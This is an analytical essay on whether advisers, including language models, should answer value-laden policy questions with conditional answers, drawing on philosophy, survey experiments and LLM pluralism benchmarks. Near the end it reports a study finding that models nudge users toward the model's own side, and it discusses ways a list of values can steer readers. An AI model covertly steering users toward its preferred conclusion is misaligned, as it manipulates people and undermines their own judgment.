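Koehler's result applies fully to the factual half of a conditional answer. When nearly all economists agree on whether jobs will be lost, presenting one who expects losses alongside one who doesn't will mislead readers about the empirical link. Adding the true number of economists on each side will only partly correct the false impression.

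A speaker can also state the main objection to a premise. This addresses whether the premise is defensible, which a label can't do. For the minimum wage, it might look like this:

> If you think the state should never forbid a wage that both sides accept, you should oppose both the rise and the current minimum wage. The usual objection is that a worker with no other offer has little real choice about accepting.

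The user now has something to consider besides how many people would agree. In a similar example from OpenAI, a model asked to argue that Stalin was a good leader should write the argument, but begin by saying that his regime was responsible for millions of deaths. But if only the libertarian premise comes with an objection, the speaker has judged that premise while appearing only to inform. The premises about poverty and jobs need objections too, and the answer soon becomes long. A reasonable compromise is to give a one-sentence objection to every premise, or to give none until the user asks.

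Stating objections doesn't suit a premise like keeping other races out, because "Critics object that this is racist" would make it sound like an ordinary disputed position. Some philosophers use the idea of public reason to filter out such premises. John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that when citizens settle constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice, they should be able to justify their positions with reasons that others, as free and equal citizens, could reasonably accept. Nobody could expect the excluded families to accept that their presence is bad in itself. Reducing poverty and saving jobs both pass easily, since people who rank them differently can still see why each matters.

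The filter has a great advantage over labels because it doesn't depend on how popular a view is. In 1844 it would have let through the premise held by the 2 percent and excluded the claim that slaveholders' property mattered more than the freedom of the people they owned. It would also have excluded the argument, made by many abolitionists, that slavery was a sin against God. Rawls thought these abolitionists could still have been faithful to public reason if their religious appeals were necessary to bring about a society in which public reasons would prevail.

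The filter would be too strict if it were used on every answer, though. Many people oppose euthanasia because they believe that only God may end a life. An answer without that premise would be useless to them and would leave everyone else with a poor understanding of the dispute. Rawls was describing how citizens should justify laws to each other. Someone who explains what follows from a religious belief isn't proposing to impose it on anyone, so an answer can include that belief. It is better to use the filter only for premises that deny some people equal standing, and to give a verdict in those cases instead of a conditional answer.

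The filter also can't settle who the "others" are. A slaveholder who counted only voters could have told himself that his reasons were acceptable to nearly everyone who mattered. Disputes about abortion and eating meat are partly about whether a foetus or a pig has interests that count, and people who apply the filter will get the result they assumed at the start. On those questions, an adviser should treat the premise as open, however few people hold it, and state it in the "if" clause: "if you think a pig's suffering matters as much as similar suffering in a person, you should support a ban on factory farming".

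## Whether conditional answers imply relativism

A pig farmer and an animal-rights campaigner could both accept that if a pig's suffering matters as much as similar suffering in a person, that favours a ban on factory farming. Some critics worry that a speaker who offers one such conditional for each value seems to treat the importance of a pig's suffering as a matter of taste. They object that anyone who answers a moral question only with conditionals is committed to relativism, and so to thinking that no standpoint on the question is correct.

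"Committed" is ambiguous. It could mean that the conditionals entail relativism, so that they can't be true unless relativism is. It could also mean that they only suggest it, as "some of the guests have left" suggests that others are still there, though it would be true even if everyone had gone. The objection is wrong that the conditionals entail relativism, but partly right that they suggest it.

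### What the words entail

An abolitionist in 1844 could agree that slavery served a planter who valued cheap cotton, and might have said so to explain why planters defended it. The abolitionist also thought that the planter's priorities were wicked, regardless of anyone's standpoint. These beliefs don't conflict. Finlay (2021) gives a similar case in *Oughts and Ends*. Clifford thinks that Max ought to face justice for his crimes, and so ought not to slip away into a crowd. If someone then asks Clifford whether Max ought to mingle with the crowd in order to evade arrest, Clifford can sensibly say yes.

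People who believe in objective moral truths need conditionals too. Suppose an economist believes that lifting one person out of poverty objectively matters more than keeping two jobs. To conclude that Congress should raise the minimum wage to $17, she also needs the conditional claim that if someone has that priority, the raise serves it. If asserting that conditional entailed relativism, so would her argument. Relativism doesn't require conditional answers either, since a relativist can say "raise it" and mean that this is true by their own moral standards.

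Some sentences that look like conditional answers come close to entailing relativism. "Which policy you favour depends on your values" is a harmless remark about the listener, but "Which policy is right depends on your values" means that two people with different values could both be right. "If you value X, you ought to do Y" has the same problem on the narrow-scope reading, on which valuing X is enough to make it true that you ought to do Y. "If you value X, that favours Y" avoids both problems.

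### What the answer suggests

The better version of the objection relies on Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975), which explains how people communicate more than they say. Grice thought listeners expect speakers to give as much information as the conversation requires, provided they have evidence for it. Suppose someone planning a holiday asks where a friend lives, and you reply "somewhere in the South of France". They will conclude that you don't know the town. Grice also imagined a tutor's reference for a philosophy job that mentions only the candidate's good English and regular attendance. The tutor must know whether the candidate can do philosophy, so the reader concludes that he can't and that the tutor would rather not write it down.

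Someone who asks whether Congress should raise the minimum wage would learn more if the speaker gave the conditionals and added that poverty matters more than jobs. A speaker who gives only the conditionals may not know which matters more, may know but prefer not to say, or may think there is no right weighting. Only the last of these is relativism. To infer it, a listener has to assume that the speaker would know the right weighting if there were one and would be willing to share it.

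The assumption that a speaker would give the right weighting if one existed suits some speakers better than others. People don't usually infer from CBO's silence that it considers every weighting equally good, because CBO is known for not making recommendations. A friend who says "it depends what you care about" probably hasn't decided. Users may be more likely to make the assumption about a language model, because it answers questions about anatomy and tax law with the same fluency.

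### "If you value racial purity"

Suppose someone asks whether people of different races should be allowed to marry, and a speaker replies, "If you value racial purity, no; if you value personal freedom, yes." Listeners will conclude that the speaker either respects racial purity as a value or thinks nobody can be mistaken about values. They won't put the answer down to modesty, because they assume any sensible speaker knows racial purity is not worth pursuing, and they see no good reason not to say so.

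Conditional answers therefore sound most relativist when the moral question is easiest. They sound much less relativist on the minimum wage, because few people expect an economist to know exactly how many jobs it is worth losing to lift someone out of poverty. This weakens the objection to conditional answers, since a speaker should usually give a verdict on the easiest moral questions anyway. That is why OpenAI's rules make exceptions for slavery and genocide.

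The same words can also be harmless in reply to a question that asks for an explanation. If a student asks why Virginia banned interracial marriage in 1924, a teacher can explain that the legislators valued racial purity and that the ban served it as they understood it.

The reply about marriage also contains a factual error. Human populations have mixed throughout their history, so there are no pure races for a marriage ban to preserve. Someone who grants that the ban serves "racial purity" has accepted a false claim about biology before any discussion of ethics.

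### Cancelling the suggestion

Grice observed that a speaker can cancel a suggestion without contradiction, as in "Some of the guests have left, in fact all of them". Similarly, a speaker can say "people who value racial purity would support the ban, and they are wrong to value it". This confirms that the conditional doesn't entail relativism, since a speaker can't cancel an entailment without contradiction. For example, it is contradictory to say "Which policy is right depends entirely on your values, but one policy is right whatever you value".

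For the minimum wage, a speaker could add one sentence:

> There may be a right way to weigh poverty against jobs, but these figures can't tell you what it is.

That disclaimer is 20 words long and would make the 140-word conditional answer on the minimum wage about a seventh longer. It is also nearly neutral, because "may" leaves relativism open. "There is a right way" would cancel the suggestion of relativism more firmly, but the speaker would be taking a side in a philosophical dispute that the user didn't ask about. Users will probably stop reading a disclaimer that appears under every answer, so it seems best to save it for questions where people might mistake silence for indifference.

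A speaker who condemns a particular value gives up more neutrality. Once the speaker has called one premise indefensible, readers will apply Grice's rule to the others and assume that the speaker would have condemned those too if they deserved it. That implication is acceptable if the speaker has considered each premise, but misleading if the speaker commented only on the one that was easiest to condemn.

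### Foot's hypothetical imperatives

On some theories of ethics, conditional answers describe morality more accurately than unconditional ones. Philippa Foot defended one such theory in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972). Kant had argued that moral requirements apply to people whatever they want. Foot replied that the rules of etiquette do too. The rule that you should answer a formal invitation in the proper form applies to you even if you don't care about etiquette, but it may then give you no reason to follow it. She thought the same was true of morality. On her view, people have reasons to be just or charitable because they care about things such as other people's suffering and freedom, and someone who cares about none of these things may be a villain without being irrational.

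If Foot was right, "if you care about poverty, you have a reason to support the rise" describes the reason accurately. A speaker who dropped the "if" would be claiming that the policy's effect on poverty gives everyone a reason, including people who care nothing about the poor. But her theory isn't relativism, because the villain's conduct is still wrong, just as the rude guest's reply is still rude, and the speaker can say so. Foot later abandoned the theory and argued in *Natural Goodness* (2001) that moral reasons don't depend on what a person wants.

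### Finlay's end-relational "ought"

Finlay goes further and argues that every "ought" is relative to some end. On his analysis, "in order to evade arrest, Max ought to mingle with the crowd" means roughly that Max is more likely to evade arrest by mingling than by doing anything else he could do. This paraphrase contains no moral vocabulary, and Finlay thinks moral "oughts" work the same way, except that the speaker leaves the end unstated.

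Finlay uses Grice to explain why moral claims still sound like demands. People usually leave an end unstated when everyone present shares it. A speaker who leaves it unstated when the listener obviously doesn't share it is talking as though the listener did, which is a way of demanding that the listener share it. Finlay compares this to announcing "In this family, we do not belch at the dinner table!"

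On Finlay's theory, "Congress ought to raise the minimum wage" is a conditional answer with the "if" removed and a demand added. A speaker who answers conditionally leaves out the demand but does not leave out any moral fact. The theory comes close to relativism, because it holds that an end can be correct only in relation to some further end. But it covers all moral language, verdicts as well as conditional answers, so a speaker's choice between the two is not evidence for or against it.

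The theory is harder to apply to things that people value for their own sake. Finlay suggests reading "suffering ought not to be inflicted on innocent people" as "in order that suffering not be inflicted on innocent people, it ought not to be inflicted", which is trivially true. He thinks the sentence can still be important, because people could use it to demand concern for the innocent. But people who argue about whether animal suffering matters seem to think that one side could be mistaken, and a difference in demands doesn't fully explain that. Finlay calls his reading speculative and says that his theory can handle such claims in other ways. For instance, the speaker may mean only that the suffering would defeat some important end, without having a particular one in mind.

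### Neutral science and the expression of attitudes

Conditional answers also have a historical association with doubts about moral truth. In *A History of Metaethics and Values in Science*, Franco connects several famous defences of neutral science with emotivism, the theory that moral judgments express attitudes and are used to influence other people's, but aren't true or false. Emotivists aren't strictly relativists, because on their theory "slavery is wrong" isn't true even relative to a particular set of values. But emotivists and relativists both deny that there is a correct set of values for an adviser to report.

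Charles Stevenson set out an influential version in 1937. He distinguished disagreement in belief, which is typical of science, from disagreement in interest, where one person favours something, another opposes it, and each wants to change the other's attitude. Evidence can help settle a disagreement in interest by changing how people feel, but it doesn't prove either side right. Stevenson thought that to ask whether something is good "is to ask for influence". If so, someone who asks whether Congress should raise the minimum wage is asking to be influenced, and a speaker who answers conditionally is refusing to do it. This helps explain why some people find such answers evasive.

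Philosophers of science made similar distinctions. Herbert Feigl, who admired Stevenson's work, argued in 1950 that science can establish which means achieve an end, but that people may disagree about ends however much they know. Carl Hempel argued in 1960 that "M is good for attaining goal G" can be rewritten without moral terms, whereas "killing is evil" expresses a standard and describes nothing. A conditional answer does almost exactly what Hempel's rewriting does. This supports the view that conditionals entail nothing about ethics, even though Hempel also held a sceptical theory about the values they leave out.

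One can accept the rewriting without the scepticism. As Franco recounts, Robert Alexander tried in 1974 to defend neutral science on grounds that any moral philosopher could accept. Alexander noticed that the older arguments fail if some value judgments follow from facts. Foot had given a possible example in 1958, the judgment that an act is rude. Calling an act rude expresses disapproval, but anyone who grants that it caused offence by showing a lack of respect has to grant that it was rude. Alexander answered that scientists still don't need to state such judgments, because their job is to describe, explain and predict.

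Franco objects that this depends on a sharp division between belief and action. If the harm from acting on a mistake affects how much evidence a scientist should demand, as Rudner argued, then values influence which descriptions scientists accept. The objection threatens the claim that the facts are free of values, but it doesn't make neutral advisers relativists. Alexander's main idea works well for conditional answers. An adviser can believe that poverty objectively matters more than jobs and that an adviser's role is to explain the effects of a policy.

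Foot's example does set a limit on conditional answers, though. If a prison guard beats an inmate for fun, saying "if you value kindness, that was cruel" is absurd, because "cruel" accurately describes the act whatever the listener values. The minimum wage is different because no similar description of its effects settles whether Congress should raise it.

### Does relativism make people behave worse?

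Even an unintended suggestion of relativism might do harm if it weakened people's morals. Tage Rai and Keith Holyoak tested for this effect in *Exposure to Moral Relativism Compromises Moral Behavior* (2013). In one experiment, participants who read a relativist argument about a custom in another culture were more likely to cheat in a prize raffle than those who read an absolutist argument. In another, people who read a relativist definition of morality said they were more willing to commit petty theft.

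Conversely, Young (2013) found that people gave more to charity after a prompt that encouraged belief in objective moral truths. But Young expected this effect only where the right thing to do was fairly clear, as with generosity, so it may not carry over to less clear questions, such as how to weigh poverty against jobs. In eight studies with more than 2,200 people, Maddux and Galinsky (2018) found that experience of many foreign countries can increase immoral behaviour by making people more relativist. That fits Rai and Holyoak's result, but travel also changes people in many other ways.

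Neither project repeated the raffle experiment. Rai and Holyoak cited two well-known 2008 studies as a parallel, in which people cheated more after reading that free will is an illusion. In *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?*, Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues ran five studies with about 2,500 people in total and largely failed to reproduce that effect. This doesn't refute Rai and Holyoak, but both lines of research depend on a short text changing how honestly people behave a few minutes later. The raffle experiment is weak evidence until someone repeats it with a large sample.

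In *Moral Believer or Moral Problem-Solver?*, Zhang, Tong and Peng (2024) criticise Rai and Holyoak's materials. Participants read about a strange custom without learning why it existed or what purpose it served in that society, which may have made morality look arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues compared relativism and absolutism with a third approach, which treats moral questions as practical problems. In one scenario, a country legalises polygamy after losing many of its men in a war. Across four studies, people who thought of morality as problem-solving considered it less universal and were more tolerant of those who disagreed, but did not behave worse. A conditional answer about the minimum wage, with its estimates of jobs and poverty, seems closer to this third approach than to an argument for relativism.

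None of these experiments gave anyone a conditional answer. Rai and Holyoak's participants read an explicit argument for relativism, whereas someone who reads "if you care most about poverty, the estimate favours the rise" would have to infer relativism before it could affect their behaviour.

### Are people relativists already?

If most people are relativists already, an answer that suggests relativism is unlikely to change their minds. In *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, Pölzler and Wright (2019) found that 117 Americans, mostly online workers and students, tended to reject objective moral truths, though philosophers had long assumed that ordinary people believe in them. Participants rejected them in 77 percent of their answers to general questions, such as whether morality most resembles science, social convention or personal taste, and in 89 percent of their answers about how to interpret disagreements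 over specific claims. About 60 to 65 percent of answers treated moral truth as relative to a culture or an individual, and most of the rest fitted emotivism or objectivism.

Participants usually had four options for rejecting objective truth and only two for accepting it, which may have inflated the figures. Some of the results are also hard to believe. For example, one claim was that it is not wrong to refuse to hire a qualified person because of their race, and only 2 percent of responses treated disagreement about this as having an objective answer. Many participants probably meant something other than relativism, such as that people do in fact disagree. Bush and Moss (2020), in *Misunderstanding Metaethics*, argue that most participants in such studies don't interpret the questions as researchers intend, and that existing methods are therefore unreliable. Pölzler and Wright tried to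 prevent this with explanations and comprehension checks, and excluded 55 of their original 172 participants, but it is hard to teach a philosophical distinction in a survey.

*Folk Moral Relativism*, a 2011 study, found that people give more relativist answers when a disagreement involves a distant culture, such as a tribe of warriors or aliens who care only about making pentagons. FORRT's *Folk Moral Relativism*, a page in a database of replications, records one attempt to repeat the study, which succeeded. But the result may have another explanation. According to *Signaling (in)tolerance* (Moss, Montealegre and colleagues, 2025), later research suggests that participants assumed the distant people didn't fully understand the acts they were judging.

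Another finding that Moss and colleagues review gives the objection some support. People are more likely to consider a moral issue objective when they think that most others agree about it, and telling them that agreement is high has the same effect. Koehler found that reading one comment from each side makes people think experts are more divided than they are. A conditional answer with one "if" clause for each value could similarly make the public look more divided than it is, and so push readers toward relativism even if they infer nothing about the speaker, but nobody has tested this.

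Moss and colleagues also studied what people think of relativists. In one experiment, 210 Americans read a survey answer attributed to a man called John. Some read that at most one answer can be correct when people disagree about a moral issue, and others read that each person can be correct by their own standards. Participants rated the relativist John as more tolerant and empathic, and as having better character. In a second study, participants rated objectivists as more serious about morality. The ratings also varied with whether the participant shared the person's moral views. Listeners who hear relativism in a conditional answer may therefore think the speaker open-minded, or doubt that the speaker cares much about poverty.

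Warnings about relativism rest mostly on theoretical speculation, according to Scientific American's *Is Moral Relativism Really a Problem?*. The same is so far true of warnings that conditional answers spread it. Researchers could test these directly with an inexpensive experiment. They could give some people the minimum wage answer with the 20-word disclaimer, others the same answer without it, and others a verdict, then ask everyone whether a person who weighs poverty against jobs differently could be making a mistake.

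## How the choice of listed values shapes the answer

A conditional answer that lists poverty, jobs and average income lets the reader choose only among values that someone else picked. Critics object that this gives whoever writes the list much of the control over the reader's conclusion. An adviser who wants Congress to pass the $17 minimum wage can list two values that favour it and one that doesn't, without ever recommending it, and many readers will think they reached the conclusion on their own.

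An adviser who gives a verdict also decides which values to consider, and chooses their weights as well, so this isn't a reason to prefer verdicts. But readers of a conditional answer may not realize that the adviser has already made a choice, as they would if they heard a verdict.

### Leaving a value out

Readers who rely on a list of values give no weight to any value missing from it. For example, an adviser who lists only the values that CBO's figures bear on leaves out freedom of contract. This way of choosing values sounds neutral, but it favours whatever is easiest to count. An adviser can also list only values that support the same side. "If you care about poverty, support the rise; if you care about the poorest fifth of families, support the rise" recommends the rise in both cases, even though it is phrased as conditional advice.

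Omissions are hard to notice because the reader has to think of the missing value unaided. They can also be unintentional. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) built a method to find what language models stop mentioning. They asked 29 models for the best or most promising solution to climate change, asking each of 64 wordings of the question 50 times. They extracted the key terms from the replies and sorted them into 48 topics. For eight families of open models, they compared versions from before and after post-training, the stage at which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably, and found that post-training changed which solutions the models brought up.

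That comparison can't show whether a missing topic should have been dropped, since a model that has learned to leave out bad ideas will also mention fewer topics. But the method would work for values too. A developer could ask a model about the minimum wage a thousand times and count how many answers mention freedom of contract.

### Splitting one value into several

Suppose a reader gives every item on a list the same weight. If the list is "economic liberty" and "reducing poverty", liberty gets half the weight. If the adviser splits liberty into "freedom of contract" and "freedom to run a business", liberty makes up two of the three items and gets two thirds, although the reader has learned nothing new about it.

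This can reverse the reader's conclusion. Say the reader scores the $17 minimum at +6 for poverty and −4 for each kind of liberty, then adds up the weighted scores, as in the additive model:

two items: (1/2 × 6) − (1/2 × 4) = 1

three items: (1/3 × 6) − (2/3 × 4) = −2/3

The reader therefore supports the rise with the first list and opposes it with the second. The answer changes when liberty gets 60 percent of the weight.

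People rarely weight items exactly equally, but they do lean that way. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight the same three objectives, spelled out in three, four, five or six items. People gave significantly more weight to the objectives described in more detail. The bias appeared with several ways of eliciting weights, and was somewhat smaller when the researchers derived the weights from people's overall judgments of the options. Weber and colleagues think that spelling out an objective makes it more noticeable and easier to bring to mind.

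*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* models people as starting with equal weights for the listed items and then adjusting too little toward their true weights. If a reader truly weights liberty and poverty equally and corrects halfway, the three-item list gives liberty about 58 percent of the weight, and the rise still narrowly wins. On this model, a single split changes the conclusions of people who were already close to the switch point, but few others.

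Averages can exaggerate the bias. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, point out that the average of many people's weights tends toward equality even when individuals don't weight equally. If half of a group puts 80 percent of the weight on liberty and 20 percent on poverty, and the other half does the reverse, the average is an even split, even though nobody in the group weighted the two equally.

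Someone who reads a conditional answer may just pick the clause that fits them best, as if choosing from a menu, rather than weigh the whole list. In *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice*, Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein offered 299 people menus of films, books, magazines and charities, with a chance of receiving what they picked. Each menu had six options of two kinds, with three listed separately and the other three together on one line. Everyone saw the same six charities, but 85 percent of people chose an animal charity when each had its own line, compared with 53 percent when the animal charities shared a line. Across the four menus, separate listing raised a group's share by 36 percentage points.

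Tannenbaum and colleagues also tested why this happens. People seemed to treat the layout as a sign of what others usually choose, and there was no support for the idea that separate items attract more attention. If people read lists of values the same way, a reader who sees liberty listed as two items and poverty as one may infer that most people who think about the minimum wage think mainly about liberty.

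Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found that grouping affected people less if they had relevant experience or strong preferences. The evidence on experience is weaker. It comes from a study of wine choices, which a reviewer in Peer Community In's *Testing the replicability of diversification bias and partition dependence* (2022) criticised for measuring expertise by bottles of wine and discarding much of its data. Zax, Bass and colleagues repeated another of the 2005 set-ups, in which people choose sweets from several bowls, and found no clear effect in three experiments with 300 participants, though they don't doubt that grouping matters elsewhere. Splitting probably has the most effect on people who haven't settled their priorities, who are also the people who most need help with the question.

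A language model may accidentally list one value twice if it mistakes two wordings of that value for two values. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) found that models asked to count the distinct opinions in a set of arguments tended to count too many.

### Names, order and evidence

"Economic liberty" and "letting employers pay less" could both describe a reason to oppose the rise, but hardly anyone would claim the second as a value. Names matter a lot in surveys. Americans have long been far more likely to say the government spends too little on "assistance to the poor" than on "welfare". In an experiment with a voting advice tool, which tested a subtler change of framing, people gave slightly more right-wing opinions when the statement had a right-wing frame, whether or not they were very interested in politics.

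Flattering and unflattering names for a value seldom mean exactly the same thing. "Letting employers pay less" describes a different and narrower value because it leaves out the worker who would rather have a job at $12 than none at $17. A fair test of a name is whether people who hold the value would accept it. They will prefer a flattering name, but that gives their value little advantage if the other values have flattering names too.

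The order of the listed values probably matters least of the five ways to steer an answer. Tannenbaum and colleagues put the shared line either first or last on the menu, and its position didn't reliably change the effect of grouping. They didn't test whether the first item on a list has an advantage in general, and on ballots it sometimes does. Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai (2008) studied California, which sets the order of candidates by lottery, and found that in general elections being listed first helped minor-party candidates but made little difference to main-party candidates. So order, too, seems to affect people most when they know or care little about the options. A language model can shuffle the list each time it answers, which removes the bias across users but not for any one user.

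An adviser can also steer the reader through the choice of evidence for each value. "CBO estimates that 400,000 people would leave poverty, while some people worry about jobs" makes the effect on poverty sound established and the effect on jobs sound like a feeling. Units can also steer the reader. CBO's estimate of the job losses can be stated as either 700,000 people or 0.4 percent of the workforce, and the second sounds much smaller.

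Leaving out the size of an effect may be the most effective trick of this kind. If a policy lifted 40,000 people out of poverty instead of 400,000, its effect on poverty should count for a tenth as much in the decision. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found that people adjust their weights less than they should when the size of the possible effect changes. An adviser can therefore pair a popular value with a real but tiny benefit and expect many readers to overrate that benefit. Giving the switch point prevents this, because it accounts for the size of both effects.

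### Voting advice tools

The best evidence that the choice of items can change a practical conclusion comes from voting advice tools, which are websites that ask for a user's opinion on about thirty policy statements and name the party whose positions match best. They are popular in Europe, and about a quarter of the Dutch electorate used one in 2002.

*Voting Aid Applications and the Effect of Statement Selection* (Walgrave, Nuytemans and Pepermans, 2009) examines a tool that recommended parties to voters, which Belgium's Dutch-language public broadcaster ran before the 2007 election. Political scientists from four universities had drawn up 50 statements, such as "Gay couples should be allowed to adopt children", and the tool used 36 of them. The researchers randomly drew 500,000 of the roughly 937 billion possible sets of 36 statements. For each set, they calculated which party the tool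 would have recommended to each of 1,000 Belgians who had answered all 50 statements.

The Christian Democrats and their electoral partner were the recommended choice for 5 percent of people under the least favourable selection of statements and 32 percent under the most favourable. The liberals' share ran from 0.3 to 23 percent. Such extremes were rare, since the Christian Democrats' share averaged 16 percent with a standard deviation of 4.1 points, so about 95 percent of selections would have put them between 8 and 24 percent. That is still a threefold difference, even though the builders had balanced all 50 statements across topics and cleared them with the parties. The results varied even more when the researchers gave more weight to the topics that each party emphasised in its manifesto.

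Choosing statements at random wouldn't have made the tool neutral either. The socialists averaged 39 percent of the recommendations, although they won only 16 percent of the vote in 2007. People vote for many reasons besides policy, so the gap doesn't prove that the 50 statements favoured the left. But if the statements did favour the left, random selections from them would tend to as well.

Walgrave and colleagues also cite a 2006 Dutch survey in which only 43 percent of people who had used two leading tools got the same advice from both. Some of the disagreement may come from how the tools calculated matches rather than from which statements they used. *A perfect match?* (2014), a later study of the Belgian tool, found that its recommendations broadly resembled what one would predict from voters' and parties' left-right positions, so the advice is not arbitrary.

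A voting advice tool adds up its users' responses for them, whereas someone reading a conditional answer can consider only the value they care about. The Belgian results therefore probably overstate how much the choice of listed values affects readers with one settled priority. They are a better guide to how it affects readers who try to consider every listed value.

### How many viewpoints a model's answer covers

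Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured how much language models leave out of their answers. The idea behind their measure comes from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), which proposed that a model could give all the reasonable answers to a question instead of picking one. The range of reasonable answers is the "Overton window", and the measure is the share of it that a reply covers:

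coverage = number of viewpoints represented / number of viewpoints in the window

A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions, so a perfect score is 1.

To find the viewpoints, the researchers recruited 1,208 Americans and used 60 questions. Fifteen of the questions were political, and the rest included "Is piracy theft?" and "Should women be mostly homemakers?". Each participant took three questions. They wrote down their own view, rated eight models' answers from 1 to 5 for how well each represented it, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants. An algorithm then grouped people who had voted alike, and the researchers treated each group as one viewpoint. An answer counted as representing a viewpoint if that group gave it an average rating of at least 4.

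| Answer | Share of viewpoints | Share weighted by group size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Best single model (DeepSeek V3) | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| All eight models' answers pooled | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Hypothetical answer covering only the largest group | 0.17 | 0.52 |

The typical answer therefore missed about 60 percent of the viewpoints, and even the eight answers together missed nearly a third. When the researchers weighted the groups by size, seven of the eight models did worse than an answer that satisfied only the largest group. These models are now well behind the most capable ones. Poole-Dayan and colleagues later scored three newer models on the political questions, using another model to predict the human ratings. Grok 4 got 0.35, GPT-5.1 got 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro got 0.19, which suggests that newer models don't automatically cover more viewpoints.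 For the original eight models, such predictions were off by up to 0.1, so the 0.02 gap between Grok 4 and GPT-5.1 means little.

The score depends on how finely the algorithm divides people, which is the splitting problem again. The algorithm found three viewpoints on trans rights and 19 on firing government workers. About 60 people answered each question, so the 19 groups averaged about three people each. On the firing question, GPT-4.1's answer represented 21 percent of the groups, but those groups contained 68 percent of the participants. On diversity programmes, one of the four groups seems to have been a single person. A score weighted by group size is a better guide when there are many tiny groups, but it favours answers that please the majority.

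Requiring a rating of 4 also makes the test strict. On gun control, seven of the eight answers failed to represent any of the six groups. An answer can include your view and still earn only a 3 because it also includes your opponents' view. For this reason, *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), which trained models to cover more viewpoints, changed the test to whether an answer contained at least one clear perspective that matched the person's own. That seems fairer for a conditional answer, since nobody should expect to agree with all of it. Neither version measures values directly, though, because people with the same values can disagree about what a policy would do.

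A longer list will always score at least as well as a shorter one, as Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, object. In practice, long answers are harder to read, and adding one group's perspective can make another group like the answer less. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends pairing coverage with a second measure:

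validity = number of listed viewpoints that people actually hold or find defensible / number of viewpoints listed

An answer that lists thirty values might cover everyone and still be mostly padding. Both measures need a reference list of viewpoints, which, according to the survey, depends on who proposed the viewpoints and who judged them defensible. A high score therefore shows that an answer matches a particular list, which is open to the same doubts as the answer.

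### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to ask for the user's values before answering, so that nobody else can omit or split them. But the question itself can contain a list. Asking whether someone worries more about the working poor or the unemployed leaves out every other value, so "What matters to you here?" is safer. People also forget values that they would recognise on a list. And models seem to give narrower answers when users reveal what they think. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models covered fewer of the claims people made in online discussions when the user had revealed a belief.

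A model could also infer a user's values from judgments they have already made. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, condensed people's past judgments into short written profiles of their values. These profiles kept more than 70 percent of the information useful for predicting the same people's other judgments. With this approach, people don't have to list their values, but they may not endorse the values in the profile.

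An adviser who takes the list from a survey or a standard inventory leaves the choice of values to people who had no stake in the question at hand. Those people still had to decide what to include and how finely to divide it. Jonathan Haidt's moral foundations theory began with five foundations, and he added liberty later. Shalom Schwartz's inventory had ten basic values in 1992 and 19 in a 2012 revision, which split universalism (concern for all people and for nature) into three and left hedonism whole. Someone who weighted the items equally would have given universalism the same weight as hedonism under the first version and three times as much under the second. Such values are also too general to apply directly to the minimum wage, so the adviser would have to decide what "universalism" implies for it.

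For a specific policy, an adviser would do better to ask a sample of supporters and opponents for their reasons and list the common ones. That would catch considerations the adviser had overlooked, though someone would still have to decide when two reasons count as one.

Advisers can also state the rule they used to choose the values. If readers treat a list's layout as a sign of what most people care about, telling them how the list was made might weaken that effect, though nobody seems to have tried this with values. Advisers could copy the fairly good rules used by builders of voting advice tools, who look for statements that are politically relevant, cover many issues and distinguish one party from another. For values, the last rule would mean including at least one that favours each policy. But many different lists can satisfy the same rule. All 50 of the Belgian statements met the builders'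 criteria, yet the Christian Democrats' share of the advice depended heavily on which 36 the tool used.

The remaining remedy is to check whether the conclusion holds with a different list of values. The list affects only the reader's overall conclusion, because each clause of a conditional answer is true or false regardless of the others. If the rise reduces poverty, for example, it does so whether or not anyone mentions liberty. An adviser can do this check in an afternoon, or in a few seconds if the adviser is a language model, by merging the values that overlap, splitting the broad ones, adding the strongest value they left out, and seeing whether a reader who weighs everything on the list would change sides.

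The reader who scored the rise at +6 for poverty and −4 for liberty would fail this check, since splitting liberty reverses the result. If the scores were +6 and −1, it would take more than six liberty items for every poverty item to do so, and the adviser could stop worrying about how to divide them. The check can't cover every possible list, and it doesn't tell the adviser which list is right when the results conflict. But the adviser can then tell the reader what the conclusion depends on:

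> I've counted freedom of contract and freedom to run a business as one value. If they matter to you separately, or if you care about something I haven't listed, such as keeping small shops open, you could reasonably reach a different conclusion.

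## How faithfully language models reason from stated values

A conditional answer can list the right values and still mislead if the model misstates what one of them implies. The risk is greatest for values the model would not put first. For example, a model that picks the $17 minimum wage when it has to choose must still tell someone who puts jobs first that CBO's estimate counts against that wage. Nobody seems to have tested whether models do this reliably on policy questions, but several studies have tested something similar.

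### Arguing a side and giving advice

The most detailed of them is the study in which Pradhan and colleagues found that models push users toward a side. Its 220 questions include 50 each on public policy, moral dilemmas, etiquette and software choices, and 20 on how far to trust AI. Each has two opposing answers, such as cancelling student debt or refusing to. The researchers put every question to six models in four ways:

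- **Forced choice:** the model has to pick one answer, which the researchers treat as its own side.
- **Advocacy:** the user asks for the strongest argument for one answer.
- **Hypothetical:** the user says that they have been asked the question, mentions leaning toward one answer, and wants help thinking it through.
- **Advice:** the user has to make the decision personally, and again mentions a lean.

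Two other models then scored the replies from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that backed the model's own side. Let s₁ be the score when the user leans toward the model's side, and s₂ the score when the user leans against it. Then

own influence = (s₁ + s₂) / 2

ask influence = (s₁ − s₂) / 2

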